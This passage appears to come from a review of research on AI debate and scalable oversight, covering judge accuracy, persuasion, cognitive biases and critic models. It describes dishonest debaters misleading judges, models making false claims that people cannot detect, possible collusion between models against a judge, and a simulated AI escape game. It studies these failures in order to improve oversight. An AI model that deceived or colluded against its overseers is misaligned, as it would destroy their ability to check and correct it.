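| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debate | Wrong verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
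| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | 8% |
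| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

(Another 13% of the wrong verdicts in debate involved a faulty question or answer key.)

A third of the mistakes in debate came from judges who stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after changing their minds. Such a judge never hears the reply to the argument that convinced them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases.

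Michael and colleagues are also encouraged that so many mistakes began with the honest debater, since better debaters should make fewer of them. They accept that better debaters would presumably also be better at lying, and add that their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues tested whether skill favours the honest side. They built 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each one wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. The debaters then played a tournament, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. From the results the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated *E*₁ is expected to beat a player rated *E*₂ with probability

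1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

so that a lead of 400 points means about ten wins in eleven games. Nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate such a rating, because it depends only on whom the judge believes.

Each debater also received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same debater argued with each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was highly rated. This matters for training because the models would learn to win verdicts on questions whose answers nobody could check.

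Consultants showed the opposite pattern, with judges becoming less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones.

Experiments with human judges gave some support to the result for debate, since the judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But picking the best of 16 drafts puts far less pressure on a judge than thousands of rounds of training would. Khan and colleagues also caution that their models had been trained to tend towards honesty, and that debate might work less well with models that try to deceive. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotes, so some of their measured persuasiveness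 may have been skill at finding the right passage.

### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the same protocols on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets, including QuALITY, came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These five covered mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge and graduate-level science. The last set combined text with images, which everyone could also see. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and the consultant, and each of four models served as the judge.

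Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. Compared with direct answering, the results depended on the judge and on whether there was anything to hide:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no gain | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
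| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the right-hand column, had the same evidence and ability as the debaters, so it was not a weaker judge. The two judges in the middle are therefore the best guide to oversight of a stronger model, and they gained little or nothing from debate. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and on those, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

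Judges were no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one, or when the debaters picked the best of four drafts. Stronger debaters also made less of a difference than Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. They led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden, but made little difference when nothing was hidden.

Kenton and colleagues caution that training the judges might change this result, because language models get a lot of practice at answering questions directly and probably very little at judging debates. They did not train the debaters either.

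### Finding evidence and weighing it

When the judge can't read the article, debate can help by passing on evidence as well as by arguing about it. Most of the gain disappears once the judge can read the article and only the arguments can help. At least part of the early success on QuALITY therefore came from delivering evidence, not from better judgement of arguments. Elasky and colleagues infer the same from the fact that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, although their own tests with visible evidence found clearer gains for some pairs of models when the critic was free to agree.

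Access to the evidence also explains why Parrish and colleagues found no gain where Khan and colleagues found one of 28 points. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the quoted passages before they read any arguments, while Khan and colleagues' unaided judges saw none of the story. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, all four judges did best when they read the article themselves, with no debate. Even the weakest judge did better with the full text than with a stronger model's selection from it.

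The inference is limited because Kenton and colleagues' questions with and without articles differ in subject and difficulty as well as in what the judge can see. They didn't run debates in which the judge could also read the article, which would have separated the effect of hiding the article more cleanly from the effects of subject and difficulty.

The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation either. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than their debaters did (402 characters against 362), but judges were still less accurate with consultants than with debaters. An opponent adds the passages that the other side would rather leave out. Two consultants who argue separately for opposite answers can do much of this without replying to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges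 who heard two such consultants were almost as accurate on easy questions as judges who heard debates (82.2% against 82.5%) and somewhat less accurate on hard ones (62.0% against 65.7%).

Finding the right passages is valuable in itself. A judge who has to rule on a dispute over ten thousand pages of records can't read them all, and having two opponents each look for the pages that hurt the other's case may be the best way to search them. But this is different from helping a judge who has read everything and still can't tell which side is right.

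### Models that pick their own side

In all of these experiments the researchers assigned the positions, whereas a model in ordinary use would usually defend the answer it believed. Kenton and colleagues estimated what would happen if models chose their own positions, without running new debates. They asked the debater model each question directly, then looked at the existing consultancies in which it had been assigned the answer it gave. For debates, they treated the debater assigned that answer as the one that had chosen its position.

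In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to believe the consultant whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge sided with the model's choice less often. This lowered accuracy somewhat when the model was right, but the judge was much better at noticing when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same for the two protocols when nothing was hidden, and higher for open consultancy when the article was hidden.

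Two judges can be equally accurate even if one makes many more false acceptances, as with Judges A and B in the earlier example. The judge in open consultancy is closer to Judge A, who accepted everything, so rewards based on its verdicts could reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

### A wider gap in ability

Kenton and colleagues compared only four judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to describe how oversight changes with the abilities of the overseer and the system being overseen. They treated oversight as a game between a guard, which in debate is the judge, and an opponent who tries to get past it. They had many models play each role, gave every model an Elo rating for each role, and compared these ratings with an Elo rating of the model's general ability.

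On a test of truthfulness with no hidden text, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a logic test, while on another reading test, BoolQ, general ability made little difference to either role. These results are somewhat encouraging because they suggest that debaters do not improve faster than judges as models become more capable. But in a game where one model hid a flaw in a computer program and another had to find it, general ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the one looking for it.

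Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to model a chain of oversight. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and so on up to the model that people want to control. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its developer. All four chances fall when the system at the end of the chain is stronger.

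These figures come from a model fitted to game results, and nobody has observed such a chain. The comparison between games may also make debate look better than it is. Engels and colleagues based their debates on Kenton and colleagues' design, in which the judge chooses between two answers. A judge guessing at random would win half of those games, so 51.7% is hardly reassuring. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, and point out that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

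### From stories to expert disputes

Reading-test questions have answers that careful readers agree on. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This let them score the verdicts, but it also excluded questions on which well-informed people disagree.

The evidence is also unusually easy to check. Both debaters accept the story as the final authority, it fits in a single file, and a program can tell whether a quotation is genuine. If two scientists disagree about whether a drug works, each can quote accurately from real studies. The judge then has to decide which study was better designed and whether its results apply to the patients in question, and verifying the quotations doesn't help with that. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would carry over to debates that draw on the published literature.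 They expect useful debates to need evidence suited to the subject, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

Some expert knowledge may be impossible to support with a quotation. An experienced radiologist might recognise a tumour after seeing thousands of other scans, without being able to point to a rule. Michael and colleagues worry that a model's knowledge could be similar, learned from so many examples that no short excerpt would justify it. A debater that had learned the right answer this way could lose to one that supported a wrong answer with a good quotation.

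The judges also differed from people who have to settle disputes about medicine, economics or politics, who often start with a firm opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer, because they had not read the story.

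## Judges with prior beliefs, persuasive speeches and group verdicts

People who judge disputes about masks or vaccines usually have an opinion before either side speaks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on such people. The study recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

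Each judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant. It had source articles to cite, and the judge could question it. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

### Judges who start with an opinion

Judges completed 448 sessions under each protocol, with these results:

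| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points (*p* < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (*p* < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (*p* = 0.2) |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy, shown in the last column, is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate, though that difference between the groups could be chance (*p* = 0.13).

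The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their views can't have misled them much on these claims. That makes the study a weak test of what happens when a judge's beliefs favour the wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues designed their disputes to test this. They wrote ten disputes on each of ten topics, so that a mistaken belief about the topic would favour the wrong side in every dispute. For example, someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will probably also think American policy in the 1970s was about research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued each dispute in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, they collected 507 usable responses from people, each of whom judged only one dispute.

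Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging for debate, but the debate group started ten points behind the other. It finished nine points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. Its final accuracy was also not far above guessing. 53 of the 92 judges were right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

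The judges' changes of mind are more informative. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy corrected about the same share of judges as debate (20% against 21%), but it misled about as many as it corrected.

Rahman and colleagues found something similar. Their figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it. Judges who started out right but unsure were much less likely to change to the wrong answer after a debate (11.8%) than after a consultancy (40.7%). Among judges who started out wrong, the share who were corrected did not differ significantly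 between the two protocols. In both studies, the main benefit of an opponent was that fewer people abandoned a correct answer.

Debate did not fully overcome mistaken beliefs. In Carro and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges who started with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with the true one. Neither increase was significant by itself after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Judges with the false belief gained more, partly because they had more room to improve, but they were still wrong more often than right.

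Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate about one dispute and then answer a question about another dispute on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% on the different question they answered after it. The corrected *p*-value is 1.0, so the experiment doesn't establish any transfer. Carro and colleagues point out that final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered the question the debate had been about. But accuracy on the related question could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so most of the benefit may have been lost.

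### How far to trust a confident judge

If judges knew when they were likely to be wrong, a developer could use their confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the probability the judge gives that the answer is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

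Judges were better calibrated after debates (0.231) than after consultancies (0.335), where a lower score is better. But the debate judges did only slightly better than someone who admitted to knowing nothing, and the consultancy judges did considerably worse. Michael and colleagues' judges had a similar problem on the reading test. Rahman and colleagues' judges were most overconfident in both protocols when they reported confidence above 80%.

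Consultancy seems especially likely to make people more confident without good reason. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but did not improve accuracy. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. Confidence after a debate was some guide to accuracy. Judges in the debate and group-discussion experiments were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who reported confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time. Using only those high-confidence verdicts would mean discarding nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

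### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, five of them commercial. Without any instruction about what to believe, the commercial models already knew most of the answers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
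| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was just short of significant, and its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = .041). All three small open models got worse, but the decline was significant only for Gemma 3 4B.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not. The table supports a narrower conclusion. The people started below 50% and had a lot of room to improve, whereas a model that is right 92% of the time has very little. After the debate, every commercial model was still far more accurate than the human judges. Carro and colleagues themselves suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. But Gemma 3 4B also had room to improve, and debate made it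 much less accurate. Perhaps it could not evaluate the arguments, like the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

To leave more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues told the models to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic. This lowered the commercial models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, both significant gains, and barely changed the other three. Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though neither change was significant.

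It's unclear what this means for a model that really is mistaken. The judge's instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates more accurately when it played the role of a person from the human study. They gave it each person's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. In these roles, GPT-4o was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew the role, and in 77.3% when they did not. Without a role it was right in 69.8%, and people were right in 70.1%. The researchers also gave model judges claims about climate change, to see whether the approach worked beyond COVID-19.

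They see promise here for supervising advanced models, but GPT-4o was both judge and debater, so the judge was not weaker. Giving GPT-4o a role also didn't make it judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with their verdicts 66.1% of the time with a role and 67.9% without one. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, is a better test of weak oversight. It scored 70.7% with debate, 19 points higher than with consultancy, but this comparison doesn't show how well Qwen would have judged the claims unaided.

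### Group verdicts

Several judges may do better than one. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about 65% when *p* = 0.6. But if *p* is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single judge, so voting alone can't correct a false belief that the judges share.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting existing participants into groups of three who had read the same debate, 72 groups in all. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it (*p* = .028). When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (*p* = .028). The weighted vote after the debate was the most accurate human verdict in the study.

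Most of that improvement came from the debates. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. The formula predicts that a majority of three such judges would be right 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the observed rate. Voting therefore added about four points to a single judge's accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right verdict in 47 groups instead of 45, too small a difference to show that it beats a simple majority.

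Discussion didn't help. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small chat groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the dispute with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

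Panels of models did no better overall. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were each assigned a belief, their accuracy rose after the debate from 50.5% to 53.8% by majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% by weighted vote, but neither gain was significant. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When the three copies had to discuss the dispute until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = .022). Judges in the minority tended to give in, and in these panels those with the right answer did so somewhat more often than those with the wrong one.

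Discussion did help one type of panel, made up of seven judges drawn from five different models and given different demographic roles. These panels improved from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = .006). But they had been right 61.3% of the time before they read the debate, so reading and discussing it gained them only about three points. The researchers changed the models and the roles together, so they can't tell which made discussion useful. They also never tried a simple vote among different models.

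### When style moves the verdict

The debaters in these experiments mostly argued from evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater could gain an advantage through style alone. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. The judges knew the story only from what the debaters told them.

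The researchers produced 68 debates. In four, both sides argued plainly. In the other 64, the researchers changed the style of one side's speeches in one of four ways, each aimed at a known weakness in human judgement. The altered side accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they named the real culprit.

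| Altered side | Judges | Share who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues estimate that the altered style moved verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimate is half the difference between the last two rows. The effect may have differed between the two speakers. Compared with the plain debates, altering the second speaker's style moved verdicts 21 points away from the first speaker, but altering the first speaker's style did not move them towards the first speaker. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this imbalance could be noise.

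The study was too small to show that any one of the four styles worked. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The overall figure may also be higher than an ordinary change of style would produce, because the researchers first tested each altered debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the altered side and none moved away. No judge heard from just one consultant, so the experiment can't show whether people are more or less vulnerable to style in a debate than with a single consultant.

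Judges had trouble noticing the changes. About 55% of those who saw an altered debate reported biased reasoning in it, but so did 49% of those who saw a plain one. The 88 people who correctly said which side was using the altered style agreed with that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Confidence was not a sign of accuracy either, since the 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time. This conflicts with what Carro and colleagues found.

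Nine of the judges who explained their decisions in writing had relied on a contradiction in somebody's account, and all nine named the right culprit. Eight of them had seen an altered debate, and only two of those eight sided with the altered speaker, compared with 63% of the other judges who explained themselves. Looking for contradictions may well be good practice, but the sample is tiny, and all nine had judged the easiest of the four stories.

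Speaking first seemed to matter more than style, but this apparent advantage may have little to do with order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story used only one speaking order, so these figures compare two stories with two others, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among judges who explained their decisions, 72% were right on the easiest story and 29% on the hardest.

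### How persuasive current systems are

Liu and colleagues told their models which style to use, but models can be very persuasive with less specific instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

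Members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 after about eight hours of paid research, and the models raised it by about 13. Letting the debaters practise against the AI and study how it would have answered in their place did not significantly improve their results. In another experiment, a model raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

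The models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the experimental conditions, how much people changed their minds correlated closely with the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

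Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use people as judges. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a judge who gives a verdict as soon as the speeches end would decide before the effect fades.

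### Whether an equal opponent cancels it out

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion without an opposing model. In a debate, each side has a model, and if both can produce claims at the same rate, neither should gain much from doing so.

How far this works depends on which weakness the debaters exploit. If judges are swayed by the number of claims, either side can exploit that, and the effects should roughly cancel. But if a judge already believes that no supersonic airliner ever flew, only the debater with the wrong answer can use that belief. An equally skilled opponent still has to overcome it, which may be why Carro and colleagues' judges with false beliefs remained below 50%.

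If the two debaters' speeches only cancelled each other out, judges would keep the opinions they started with. For debate to make judges more accurate, the debater with the right answer needs an advantage the other cannot match. On the reading test, that advantage was probably evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues found that judges on this test became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive.

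The best evidence on equal opponents comes from Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, who each used the same model in debate and consultancy. The model talked people out of a right answer much less often when it faced an equally skilled opponent. However, Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, about a third of what Hackenburg and colleagues' models wrote per reply. With no limit, a dishonest debater could make more false claims than its opponent could answer, and judges who can't spot false claims would probably believe some of the unanswered ones. A word limit would reduce this risk but also leave less room for evidence.

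Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to respond to the new style. Their results therefore don't show whether an opponent can cancel the effect of style. A model trained to win debates might learn to point out the other side's use of style, or it might copy it. Copying could make the contest more even but the speeches less useful to the judge. To test these possibilities, researchers would need debates in which both sides use the altered style, and others in which the opponent can respond to it.

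## When a critic's objection helps the judge

In most of the debates described so far, the researchers assigned one model to argue against the other, so the fact that it objected gave the judge no information. But if a critic is free to agree and objects mainly to wrong answers, its objection is evidence of an error even before the judge reads the argument.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers and 200 of them are wrong. The critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. The judge checks each objection, upholding 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. In this illustrative example, every objection to a wrong answer counts as sound.

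| | Wrong answers (200) | Right answers (800) | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| Critic stays silent | 40 | 680 | 6% |
| Judge upholds the objection | 144 | 36 | 80% |
| Judge dismisses the objection | 16 | 84 | 16% |

The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds of an error after an upheld objection = (200/800) × (0.80/0.15) × (0.90/0.30) = 4

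Odds of four to one mean an 80% chance. The middle factor depends on how well the critic tells wrong answers from right ones, and the last depends on how well the judge tells sound objections from unsound ones. If the judge just repeats what the critic says, it upholds every objection, so the last factor is 1 and the chance of an error stays at 57%.

A judge who checks the critic's objections is right 91% of the time, compared with 84% for a judge who rejects every answer the critic objects to. The judge who checks rejects fewer right answers (36 instead of 120) but accepts more wrong ones (56 instead of 40).

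The first factor depends on the generator. If only 5% of its answers were wrong, an answer the same critic objected to would have a 22% chance of being wrong, or 46% if the judge upheld the objection. A critic that works well with a mediocre generator could therefore raise mostly false alarms about a better one.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. For each aspect, the model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Two reviewers looked for flaws in each summary, one unaided and one with up to eight critiques from the model.

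Reviewers with the model's help found about 50% more flaws than reviewers without it. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided reviewers. The people who had written those summaries judged 71% of the aided reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided reviewers', so the extra criticisms were not noticeably worse.

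When the model had written the summary, reviewers found something to criticise in 78% of cases with help and 54% without it. This increase is harder to interpret because nobody had an independent list of the flaws in those summaries. The largest increase was in minor criticisms, and Saunders and colleagues admit that some were nitpicks. They also say that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

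### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A model may detect that an answer is flawed without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries and then picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, and people judged how serious the criticisms were.

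Choosing summaries with the estimates gave better results than choosing them with the critiques, and the gap was about the same for larger models. The estimates also did better on a set of logic problems, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test. Flaws the model could have explained may not account for the whole gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might, for example, recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed.

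This gap limits how useful a critic can be to a judge. An objection without a reason is still evidence, but the judge can't check it, so it never gets the judge past the 57% in the example. The honest debater in the prime-number dispute has the same problem.

### Critics that invent bugs

A critic reviewing computer code can at least point to a line and say what goes wrong there. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

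For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed code by hand, spending about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries, but believe some people could still outperform the models.

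The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but still often. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, though still more than contractors working without it.

Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 versions of each critique and choosing among them with a score that gave a bonus for every problem listed. A larger bonus increased both the real bugs caught and the false ones invented. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose a critic objected to 90% of wrong answers instead of 80%, but also to 30% of right ones instead of 15%. Its objections would be less informative, because the chance that an answer it objected to was wrong would fall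 from 57% to 43%.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding incorrect objections is best for training. OpenAI later trained a code reviewer that can search a whole repository and run the code. OpenAI reports that these tools increased both the share of real bugs found and the share of objections that were correct. For everyday use, it gives more weight to making correct objections than to finding every bug, because engineers may not tolerate an impractical safeguard.

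On general questions, CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a contractor had rated flawless. A second contractor then reviewed each of these answers with the critique, which led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because CriticGPT had already picked out the answers behind the 24% figure, and its critiques may have influenced the reviewers.

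Neither experiment measured whether a judge's final verdicts became more accurate. McAleese and colleagues assume that contractors who catch more bugs will produce better training data, but warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts directly. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Software could check every answer, and the judge saw the whole problem.

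In each of five pairings, a stronger model was both generator and critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The critic read the generator's answer, decided whether it agreed, and explained why. After two rounds of speeches by both sides, the judge accepted or rejected the answer. In consultancy, the generator defended its own answer.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critic's agreement or disagreement counts as its verdict, and its score is calculated here from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report.

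| Generator and critic / judge | Task | Judge with answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
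| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings, although a simpler judge prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pairing to 7 points. Debate made no significant difference on the last two pairings, and the samples were large enough to make a gain of more than 3 to 5 points unlikely. The gains on the first three pairings are clearer than those Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 when the judge could see everything.

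Debate helped in three pairings, mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong answers than they did after consultancy. As a share of all answers, false acceptances fell from 18.3% to 8.3% with the Gemini models, from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen models. False rejections changed by less than 3 percentage points. The judges in these debates still accepted about 22% of the wrong answers with Gemini, 47% with Opus and 33% with Qwen.

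Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing a debate helped the Opus judge in a different way. Without the debate, the judge rejected many right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. Debate cut these false rejections from 21.0% of all answers to 0.8%, while false acceptances rose slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%.

### A better critic than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at classifying answers than the judge is alone and the judge checks objections instead of repeating them.

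The scores in the table fit the condition on the critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic scored at least 12 points higher than the judge did when it saw only the answer. In the other two, the smaller Qwen critic scored no better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic scored worse. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that difference alone doesn't explain why debate helped in only three.

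The critics' error rates also show what their objections were worth, in the terms of the earlier example:

| Critic | Wrong answers it objected to | Right answers it objected to | Chance of an error after an objection | Chance of an error after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 1% | 97% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 49% | 3% | 92% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | 85% | 9% |
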